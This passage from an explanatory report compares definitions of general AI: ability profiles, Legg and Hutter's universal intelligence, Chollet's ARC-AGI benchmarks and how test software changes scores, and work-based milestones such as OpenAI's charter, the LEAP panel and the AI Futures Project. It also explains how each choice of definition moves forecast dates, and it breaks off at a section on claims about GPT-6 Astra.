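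DeepMind's procedure has three stages. First, testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, and an independent party should check the tasks and results. The formats should vary, since the wording or layout of one test can affect scores for reasons unrelated to the ability. Next, a large sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of these adults the system outperforms on each faculty and plot the ten percentages as a profile.

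Burnell and colleagues want each score to come with an estimate of its uncertainty, because a test may measure something other than the intended faculty and a model may give different answers to the same question. Their paper profiles three invented systems rather than real ones because many of the necessary tests did not exist yet.

To get those tests, Burnell and colleagues announced a public contest with $200,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. It covered the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Submissions ran from 17 March to 16 April 2026, with results due on 1 June. According to *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), an account by an entrant in the executive functions track, the contest was meant to address a problem with existing benchmarks, which mix recall with reasoning, so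 a high score may mean only that a model has seen something similar before.

On 24 November, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) announced a later DeepMind test, which has 544 simple prompts. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the test checks whether a model answers everyday questions correctly every time, and that a further $50,000 in prizes is available for finding tasks the best models still fail. Consistency is a demanding standard, because a model that is right 95% of the time has only about a 60% chance of being right ten times in a row, if its errors are independent. A profile that records only whether a system can do something will miss this inconsistency.

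### Whether a theory about people applies to machines

Factor analysis identifies abilities from differences in people's performance, so it can't detect an ability that everyone in a sample has equally, however important that ability is. Knowing that an object still exists when it is out of sight is probably an example among healthy adults. A machine could lack such an ability and still have every ability on a list based on factor analysis alone.

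People who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others, so a psychologist can learn a lot about someone from a few tests. Machines' abilities can be much more uneven. GPT-4 scored 8 out of 10 for knowledge and 0 for reasoning, a combination that would be very strange in a person. A good result on one test is therefore weaker evidence about a machine's other abilities than it would be about a person's.

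Hendrycks and colleagues answer that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so any list of abilities has to start with theirs. They also test many narrow abilities directly, instead of using a few broad tasks that a system might solve by a roundabout method. Direct testing largely deals with the second problem, because testers who check every ability don't need to infer one from another. The first problem remains, since nobody can test for an ability missing from the list.

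Some evidence suggests that machines have a general factor of their own. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which many abilities of AI systems correlated strongly with the computing power used to train the systems. But even if models improve at everything with more computing power, their abilities might not divide into the same ten groups as people's.

Burnell and colleagues claim less for their list. They think some parts of human cognition are probably irrelevant to machines, and they note that AI already has abilities that people lack, such as perception through lidar (laser ranging). They expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long tasks, but they say researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance in real situations. A list of human faculties is a reasonable checklist for whether a machine has matched people. It is less useful for predicting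 what a machine will be able to do at work, and neither team offers its list as a substitute for testing that directly.

### Why the weights should be equal

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, though there is no strong theoretical reason to count mouse speed as much as reasoning. They acknowledge that other weights could be just as reasonable.

Changing the weights has a modest effect on GPT-5's score of 57%. The score rises to 60% if the speed domain is left out, and falls to 51% if the weight of memory storage is doubled to 20% and the other nine domains share the rest equally. In Fourati's figures, switching from an ordinary to a geometric mean makes a far larger difference.

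The weights affect how close a system seems to be to AGI, but not when it gets there. A system with full marks in every domain scores 100% under any weights and any of Fourati's averages, and a system that falls short in any domain with nonzero weight scores below 100%.

### Whether outside tools may stand in for a missing ability

Hendrycks and colleagues mostly do not count workarounds that make up for a model's weaknesses, which they call "capability contortions". For example, a language model with no long-term memory can reread its notes at the start of every conversation, and one that misremembers facts can search the web. The researchers forbid search tools in their tests of common sense, though they allow them for questions about current affairs.

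They argue that feeding all of its notes back into a model takes a lot of computation, can overload its attention, and will not work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. They also argue that search retrieves facts from a database but does not give a system a memory of its own experiences. They suggest that an add-on module could serve as a real long-term memory if it kept adjusting the model as it learned.

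Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how their systems work, the parts may not be separable, and results for a bare model would not show how the product performs. They admit that this is odd, like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system looks up historical events online, the test measures its ability to search instead of its memory. They would handle such cases individually, and would at least give the human participants the same tools.

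The disagreement is partly a factual one about whether notes and search fail over several weeks. If they do, a test of that length will show it, and there is no need to ban them in advance. If they work, a forecaster who cares about the effects of AI has little reason to exclude them. But someone who wants to know why a system fails still needs tests without tools.

### The weakest ability sets the date

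Under the strict reading, in which a system must reach the standard in every domain, AGI arrives when the last domain does. If nine domains reach it by 2028 and memory storage takes until 2036, the date is 2036. The probability of AGI by year *t* can therefore be no higher than the probability for the least likely domain:

P(AGI by *t*) ≤ the smallest of P(domain 1 by *t*), …, P(domain 10 by *t*)

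The chance that AI reaches the required level in all ten domains may be much lower than the chance that it does so in any one of them. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 90% chance of reaching that level in each domain by 2030. If the domains are independent, the chance of success in all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If they all succeed or fail together, it is 90%. The true figure is probably in between, because the same companies, computers and research ideas drive progress in all of them.

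Extrapolating from the total score can give a misleadingly early date for AGI. GPT-5 came out a little under two and a half years after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more. At that pace, the remaining 43 points would take until early 2029. But both models scored 0 on memory storage, so the gain came entirely from other domains and can't be used to predict when memory storage will be solved. Forecasters have to judge that separately. It could be soon, since a domain can stay at zero for years and then improve quickly once researchers find a method that works.

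A definition of this kind must also set how strong each ability has to be. Burnell and colleagues write that a system that lags behind humans in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. If "lags behind" means scoring below the median person, most people would fail too. With ten unrelated faculties, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities do correlate, and if every pair correlated at 0.5 with bell-shaped scores, one person in eleven would pass. But a system with no long-term memory has a much more serious problem than a person at the 40th percentile for attention, who still functions perfectly well. A minimum somewhat below the median in each faculty would rule out serious gaps without demanding more balance than most people have, and would put the arrival of general AI earlier.

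Hendrycks and colleagues also list kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that can design a pandemic virus and one that can do all of AI research without human help. A system could do either and still score badly on parts of their AGI test, such as rhythm and mazes.

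## Defining general AI by how efficiently it learns

A profile of abilities shows what a system can do when tested, but not how it acquired those abilities. Two systems with identical profiles could perform very differently on a task new to both. Some researchers therefore define general intelligence by how well, or how quickly, a system learns unfamiliar tasks.

### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed the broadest definition of this kind. They wanted it to apply to people, dogs, robots and programs, so they looked for what psychologists' definitions had in common. They concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that responds. The environment also conveys the goal through rewards, because a tester cannot explain it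 in words to a dog or to most machines.

Speed of learning matters in Legg and Hutter's account. They point out that solving a hard problem immediately depends on experience, while solving it eventually may take little intelligence, since trying a vast number of solutions can work.

Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ.

- π is the agent, and Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is its universal intelligence.
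- μ is one environment out of all those that a computer could simulate and whose total reward has a limit.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. A slow learner gets less wherever early rewards count.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.

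The two researchers' earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, explains that the weights cannot all be equal because there are infinitely many environments. Giving simple environments more weight also follows Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

Suppose there were only two environments, A and B. A has a complexity of 3 bits and so a weight of 1/8, while B has a complexity of 6 bits and a weight of 1/64.

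| Agent | Reward in A | Reward in B | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9/8 + 0/64 = 0.113 |
| All-rounder | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7/8 + 1/64 = 0.103 |

The specialist wins, although it is helpless in B. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes the same objection to the full formula. An agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

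The result also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. If B took 3 bits to describe in a different language and A took 6, the all-rounder would score higher, by 0.136 to 0.014. Switching languages can change a complexity measurement by only a limited number of bits, but each bit changes a weight by a factor of two.

Nobody can calculate the score of a real system, even in principle. Finding K(μ) would mean running every shorter program to see whether it reproduces the environment, but some of those programs never stop, and no general method can identify them all. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) calls this one of the definition's two major limitations, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the formula as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter described mathematically but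 nobody can build, has the highest possible score.

Universal intelligence does not provide the checkable threshold that a forecast needs. Its main legacy is the idea of testing agents in many unfamiliar, interactive environments. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed a practical test based on this idea, and the AGI Society lists it among proposed tests for general intelligence.

### Skill bought with training data

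Legg and Hutter's formula gives an agent credit for its rewards whatever it knew beforehand. Because training data can buy skill at a known task, François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that prior knowledge and practice have to count against a system. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the terms for how difficult the tasks are, the idea is roughly

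intelligence ≈ new skill gained / (prior knowledge + experience)

If two programs each learn to win 80% of their games at an unfamiliar board game, one after 20 practice games and the other after 2 million, they are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by this measure. If the first program's developers built in the winning strategy, that knowledge is counted in the denominator and most of the program's advantage disappears.

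Knowledge and practice have no common unit, so the fraction is hard to calculate. Chollet tried to hold the denominator constant by designing a test that requires only knowledge almost everyone has and gives every test taker the same few examples.

### An ARC-AGI puzzle

Chollet published the test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), with the 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colors. The invented puzzle below uses the same format, with R for red, B for blue and G for gray.

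```
Example 1        Example 2        Example 3        Test
in     out       in     out       in     out       in     out
R..    ...       ...    ...       .B.    ...       R.B    ???
...    ...       .R.    ...       ...    ...       ..R    ???
...    ...       ...    ...       ...    .B.       ...    ???
...    R..       ...    .R.       .G.    .G.       G..    ???
```

The first example fits at least three rules: move the cell down three rows, turn the grid upside down, or let the cell fall to the bottom. In the second example, moving down three rows would push the red cell off the grid, and turning the grid upside down would put it in the third row, so only falling fits. The third example shows that a falling cell stops when it lands on another one. In the test grid, the red cell on the left therefore comes to rest on the gray one. On the right, the red cell falls to the bottom and the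 blue one lands on top of it.

Most adults would solve this puzzle in seconds without having seen it before. They need to know that objects persist and that things fall, but they don't need any facts from school. Memorizing the answers to a thousand other puzzles would help a program little, because each puzzle has its own rule.

### Three versions and their scores

| Version | Released | What the test taker does | Early AI score | Best model by late November 2026 |
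|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Infers a rule from pairs of grids | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Does the same with longer chains of rules | 24% (best contest entry, 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Plays an unfamiliar game without instructions | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 100% |

The latest scores come from *Results* by ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up to run the tests and an annual contest.

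According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, scores on the first version of ARC-AGI rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, even as language models grew larger. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Unlike the earlier models, o3 reasoned at length before answering. It had also trained on the public practice puzzles.

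The second version kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle, up from about 30. Cost matters as well as score, because a system should not get full credit for brute force on a test of efficiency. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 45% at $77 per puzzle, and that a system from the company Poetiq then reached 54% at $31.

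*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a weakness in both versions. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, then repeat this millions of times. The model eventually needs little or no on-the-spot learning because it has practiced on something close to every test puzzle. The foundation believes this has happened, whether or not anyone intended it. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the colors that ARC-AGI puzzles assign to particular numbers, though its instructions mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colors. This is good evidence that the model's training data included a lot of ARC-AGI material, but it doesn't show how much that material raised its score.

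The third version consists of games in which a player sees a 64-by-64 grid, has a few possible actions, and must discover the rules and the goal by trying things. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, so that practice on the public games should help less.

Scores on this version depend on how many actions a player needs. For each completed level, the score is

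(actions by the human baseline / actions by the AI)²

with a cap slightly above human level. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Thinking does not count as an action, however long it takes.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the baseline is roughly the median among only those who finished the level. A game could be included in the test even if only two of the ten completed it. A typical person would therefore not necessarily score 100%, even though ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games. OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

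### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 55 of the private games. The model scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the higher figure.

The test software, or harness, passes each new screen to the model and sends the model's action back to the game. The standard version lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The alternative, called a provider adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. The two headline scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons, so the table compares scores at the same setting.

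| Reasoning setting | Standard software | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

The reasoning setting hardly mattered with the adapter. But Astra did much better with maximum reasoning than with none when it used the standard software, perhaps because the extra reasoning partly made up for the reasoning it had lost.

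In the adapter run at the maximum setting, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model had worked out a game's rules, it generally played about as efficiently as a person, though ARC Prize had expected AI to need more exploration than people even when it succeeded.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third setup that let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then three more to handle combat, predict the patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened. This looks a lot like learning a game, but the results are not comparable with those of the human testers, who had no such tools.

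Astra did worse by other measures of efficiency. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. The action count also leaves out what Astra learned in training. ARC-AGI-3 tries to make that knowledge irrelevant by using new games, but it does not subtract the knowledge, whereas Chollet's fraction would. Some researchers therefore work on much smaller systems. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by Vakde, describes a small model that started with no training and reached that score after an hour and a half on one graphics card. Vakde considers even the first version of the test unsolved if the aim is to learn from little data.

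### Testing a model or a whole system

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar gap for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about five weeks before Astra's release. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

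A person in the same position would have to play chess while forgetting the plan after every move, with only a notepad to rely on. That is a poor test of whether someone can learn chess. But deciding what to write down is a skill, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

A high score is harder to credit to the model when the software around it contains advice about the games. Researchers at Duke University built a harness with a few public games in mind. It raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, but the score stayed at 0% on another game. Much of the intelligence behind the first result came from the researchers. Chollet made roughly the same distinction when responding to OpenAI's July results. The Decoder quotes him as accepting settings that "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and that every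 customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost.

The adapter score is therefore the better evidence of whether AI can learn unfamiliar games, since the adapter knows nothing about them. The standard score is better for comparing companies' models, because all of them get the same software. The choice can change which model comes first:

| Model | Standard software | Score on ARC Prize's results page |
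|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the three later models come from Faisal. GPT-6.2 Astra leads in one column and Claude Fable 5.2 in the other.

### Why a perfect score does not prove general intelligence

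ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a perfect score would not prove a system had reached AGI, and it repeated this after testing Astra. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the designers intended each one to take people no more than about 20 minutes. A system that learns such games quickly might still be slow to learn nursing or how to run a business, where the goals are unclear and feedback may take months. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, similarly expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks and the best performance in fields where a computer can check the answer.

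The games are also a weak test of lasting memory, which was the weakest ability in GPT-5's profile. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. The underlying model did not change during the test, and the entry learned only by keeping its recent history in context and writing confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful programs to files. This method is enough for a short game but may not be enough for a skill that takes a person years to learn.

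The test can therefore rule out AGI more convincingly than it can confirm it. A system does not meet the definition if it cannot learn simple games as quickly as ordinary people, but doing so is only one of many possible tests. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test whether AI can create new ideas. That may be a different kind of standard, because the first three versions used tasks that ordinary people could do, while many people never invent anything important. A system might fail the new test and still learn as well as most humans.

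### What this does to a forecast

Under this definition, a forecast depends on how quickly systems learn unfamiliar tasks, which rising scores on familiar ones may not show. Suppose a company trains a model on a hundred times more accounting problems and its accounting score rises from 60% to 95%. If the model still needs as many examples as before to learn a new kind of task, it is no closer to AGI in Chollet's sense.

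In autumn 2026, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 81.7% on the second, but only 2.55% on the third. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.81%. Unsuitable test software may explain part of the drop. Even so, anyone who judged these models by the grid puzzles in the first two versions would have badly overestimated how well they would do on the third version's games.

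Extrapolating from past scores on a learning test is also unreliable. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose by five points between 2020 and 2024. At that rate, reaching 75% would have taken more than fifty years, but o3 did it before the end of 2024. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score for a general-purpose model rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 99.9% in September. Progress on such tests seems to come in jumps, when researchers find a method that works or remove an obstacle such as lost reasoning. A forecast based on these tests should therefore cover a wide range of dates, with a substantial chance of early ones.

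The resolution criterion also needs to rule out practice on the test games. It might require a general-purpose system to match the human baseline on 95% of levels in games designed after its release, using only software that its provider offers to every customer. That would settle whether AI learns short games as efficiently as people do. A criterion for AGI would need to include skills that take longer to learn, such as a trade or a musical instrument, and nobody has yet built a benchmark that compares people and machines on those.

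General AI could arrive earlier or later under this definition than under one based on existing skills. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns quickly but cannot yet do much, and an AI like this could meet Chollet's definition years before anyone could employ it. An AI that learns slowly might do most office jobs after enormous amounts of training, but still need engineers to prepare it for each new job.

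## Defining general AI by the work it can do

Under work-based definitions, a system qualifies as general AI based on the jobs it can do, regardless of how it learned to do them. The ability to do bookkeeping counts equally whether the system needed ten examples to learn it or a million.

In 2005, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed a definition of this kind to replace the Turing test, and the Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes it. Programs would pass his "employment test" if they could perform "the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", and researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines do acceptably. The jobs include manual work, and the Foresight Institute treats making coffee in a randomly chosen home as a special case of the test. The standard is fairly low, because machines need not work better than people, and the test sets no limit on cost.

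OpenAI's 2018 charter sets a higher standard but covers a narrower range of tasks. AGI has to outperform people, but only at "most economically valuable work". The charter doesn't list the jobs, set a cost limit or name who would judge whether a system qualifies. "Most" is also ambiguous. Suppose an economy has 40 office workers earning $100,000 each and 60 manual workers earning $50,000 each. An AI that does all the office work does 57% of the economy's work measured by pay, but only 40% measured by number of workers.

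This vagueness matters because OpenAI attached a promise to the definition. If a safety-conscious project with the right values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Two people could disagree about that forecast simply because they measure "most" differently. OpenAI has since put less emphasis on AGI in a new set of principles, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

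### Every task or every occupation

People who survey AI researchers need a more precisely defined event. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked about two. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives once machines can do every task without human help, and do it both better than people and at lower cost. Full automation of labor arrives when people can build machines that do the same for every occupation. Both questions included instructions to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

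Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. Yet researchers in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2116, 69 years later. Grace and colleagues do not know why. They point out that only the HLMI question assumed that science would continue without major disruption. The people who estimated full automation had also just given dates for four occupations, including surgeon, and had tried to think of one that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract.

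### The expert panel's wording

In spring 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answered a question with a much longer definition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available system that

- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job
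- costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor.

For this question, AGI exists once more than half of the panelists agree that it does. The institute fixed the standard for human performance at its 2025 level. Otherwise the standard would rise as AI improved, because professionals who use AI would get better at their jobs.

The definition requires a system to meet the threshold in every occupation, so one that can do 99% of the tasks in hundreds of occupations but only 85% in another would fail. A system could still pass without fully automating any job, because it can leave out up to a tenth of the tasks in each.

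A footnote in the same post summarizes the event as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This summary sets a higher standard of skill than the 90th percentile and omits the cost limit. The panel's median of 2050 is best quoted with the full definition and a note that the date assumes AGI arrives before 2100.

### What a company would rather lose

People who forecast the automation of AI research mostly avoid the term "AGI". The AI Futures Project uses narrower milestones, two of which involve a company choosing between human workers and AI.

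- **Automated Coder (AC).** The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This wording comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).** A company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the best human researchers in the world working without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, call this a rough description.
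- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).** The AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the test is whether it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Here the question is whether employers in general could do without their remote staff.

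Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, provides a way to see what such choices imply. Let B be an organization's output when people and AI work together, H its output with people alone, and A its output with AI alone. Cotra defines three milestones:

| Milestone | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | A > 0 | AI alone can just barely keep the work going |
| Parity | A > H | Losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people |
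| Supremacy | A > B | Output would rise if the people left |

AC is essentially parity for coding. Suppose a company's engineers and AI together produce 100 units of software a month, the engineers alone would produce 20, and the AI alone would produce 30. The company would rather lose its engineers than the AI, so AC has arrived. But firing the engineers would still cut output by 70%, so the company has a strong reason to keep them. A forecast that AC will arrive therefore does not imply that programmers will lose their jobs.

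Cotra previously used a stricter definition, under which AI research is fully automated if progress would slow by less than 25% after the leading company fired all its technical staff (A > 0.75B). A company with the numbers above would be far from meeting it. Cotra warns that when people expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple their median forecast.

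SAR is also stricter than parity, because the AI has to outdo the best researchers in the world, not just the company's own. It covers both coding and research judgment, including which experiments to run and what to learn from them.

These milestones limit computing power instead of money. In the 2025 version, an AC may use 5% of the company's computing power. A SAR may use 1% for research judgment, because companies currently use more human labor for coding than for choosing experiments. TED-AI must be able to do any 10% of the remote jobs at once, using half the computing power available for AI in the United States.

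A system could meet either the TED-AI definition or the panel's definition of AGI without meeting the other, even though the two sound similar. A system that fully automates 95% of remote jobs and is useless at the rest would be TED-AI, but it would fail the panel's requirement to cover every occupation. A system that does exactly 90% of the tasks in every office job could meet the panel's definition without fully automating any job.

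### An accountant at seven times the cost

Suppose an AI system already on sale does 92% of an accountant's tasks better than an accountant at the 90th percentile, but cannot do the other 8%. All the tasks are non-physical, and the system costs seven times as much as a human accountant for the same work. Suppose also that it does equally well in every other office job, at the same relative cost.

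| Wording | Does 92% of the tasks suffice? | Is seven times the cost allowed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test | Unclear | Yes | Depends on whether an employer would accept a job with 8% missing |
| OpenAI's charter | Yes, for accounting | Yes | Passes if office work is "most" valuable work and the system needs little supervision |
| HLMI | No, it needs every task | No, it must be cheaper | Fails |
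| Full automation of labor | No, it needs the whole occupation | No, it must be cheaper | Fails |
| LEAP's AGI | Yes, it needs 90% | No, the limit is five times | Fails only on cost |
| AC and SAR | Not relevant | Not relevant | Accounting does not count |
| TED-AI | No, it must fully automate jobs | Depends on computing power | Fails |

The choice behind AC also applies to an accounting firm. With a fixed budget, the firm could buy only a seventh as much work from the AI as from its accountants, and the AI would leave out 8% of that work. The AI alone would produce about 13% of what the accountants produce (0.92/7), so the firm would rather give up the AI than the accountants. The AI would produce even less if the rest of the work depended on the missing tasks, as it would if the AI could not do the final checks.

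If the cost of running the system halves every year, the system will come within the panel's cost limit in about six months and become cheaper than an accountant in just under three years. Even then, HLMI would not have arrived if the system needed ten years to become able to do the last 8% of the tasks. A cost limit delays the date only if the system becomes capable enough before it becomes cheap enough.

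### How each choice moves the date

Leaving physical work out of the definition can only make the date earlier. If an accountant sometimes counts stock in a warehouse, HLMI requires a machine that can do that too, whereas LEAP's definition excludes it. The difference in dates depends on how far robotics lags behind the automation of office work, so a forecaster who includes physical jobs needs a separate forecast for robotics.

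Comparing AI with top workers instead of average ones makes the arrival date of general AI later, though perhaps only slightly in fields where AI moves quickly from average to excellent. The 90th percentile is also an ambiguous standard, because an accountant at the 90th percentile overall is probably not that good at every task. Beating that person on a given task is therefore usually easier than beating 90% of accountants at it.

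A strict cost limit makes the date later as well. Without any limit, a system that cost a million dollars per tax return could count as AGI, although hardly anyone would use it. The panel's limit excludes such cases but still allows AI to be more expensive than people. It applies to the cost of running the system and does not directly count the cost of training. The definition also needs to specify whose wages count. A system that costs $140 an hour is seven times as expensive as an accountant who costs $20 an hour, but only 1.75 times as expensive as one who costs $80. If those were the rates in two countries, the system would meet the panel's limit only in the country with the higher rate.

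The date also depends on how close to ordinary use a system must be. For the narrower tasks in their survey, Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it in less than a year, even if no such system existed yet. The panel requires a system that people can buy, which excludes anything a company keeps to itself. A question about actual employment would probably give an even later date, since firms take time to reorganize. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, similarly separates the time until someone develops a system from the time until it affects the physical world.

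Politics can also delay a system. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, without delays such as a government slowdown. Its dates should therefore be earlier than those of someone who has the same view of the technology but expects regulation to slow it down.

### Who decides

It would be hard to judge whether AC or SAR had been reached, because no company is likely to face the choice they describe. Outsiders would have to estimate what a company could produce without its engineers or without its AI, and the company has most of the evidence. Cotra expects people to have trouble noticing even adequacy, because nobody would hand research over to AI that could only just do it.

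The panel settles its question by majority vote. In a 2022 tournament, the same institute instead relied on one person, asking forecasters to predict when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Suppose the years in which five experts would first affirm this are 2032, 2036, 2040, 2047 and 2060. A majority vote gives 2040, while a question that relies on one of them could give any of the five dates. One person may also die or retire before a question about 2100 is settled. A panel can replace its members, but the new ones may have different standards.

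Forecasters in the tournament seem to have expected Bostrom to be fairly easy to satisfy. Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, compares their answers with a later survey that defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound transformation. Superforecasters, who have strong records in earlier tournaments, gave a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050, but a 13% chance of the labor-based event by 2070. The experts' figures were 45.5% and 25%. The comparison is rough, because the later survey had more respondents and no incentives for accuracy. Still, both groups gave the labor-based event a lower chance despite allowing twenty more years for it, which suggests that the wording made a real difference.

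A vote is also a different event from the arrival of AGI. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, illustrates this with an earlier panel question about whether AI progress would be rapid by 2030. Someone might think that rapid progress has a 23% chance, that the panel would recognize it 90% of the time, and that the panel would wrongly report it 20% of the time if it had not happened. The chance that the panel says "rapid" is then

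0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 0.36

This person should answer 36%, although their own probability of rapid progress is 23%. The panel's mistakes can also lower a forecast. Someone who is 80% sure of AGI by some date, and expects the panel to be wrong 10% of the time whether or not AGI has arrived, should forecast a 74% chance of a yes vote.

The institute told titotal that it uses such questions because it can score the answers and trusts the panel's collective judgment more than any individual's. Both are good reasons, but a 50% forecast could come from someone who is unsure about AI or from someone who thinks the panel votes at random. titotal recommends asking people for their own probability as well as a forecast of the vote. Readers could then tell how much of a late date reflects doubts about the technology rather than about the panel.

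## Deciding whether a system already qualifies

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within days, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had linked it to the arrival of AGI.

### What Brockman and Huang claimed

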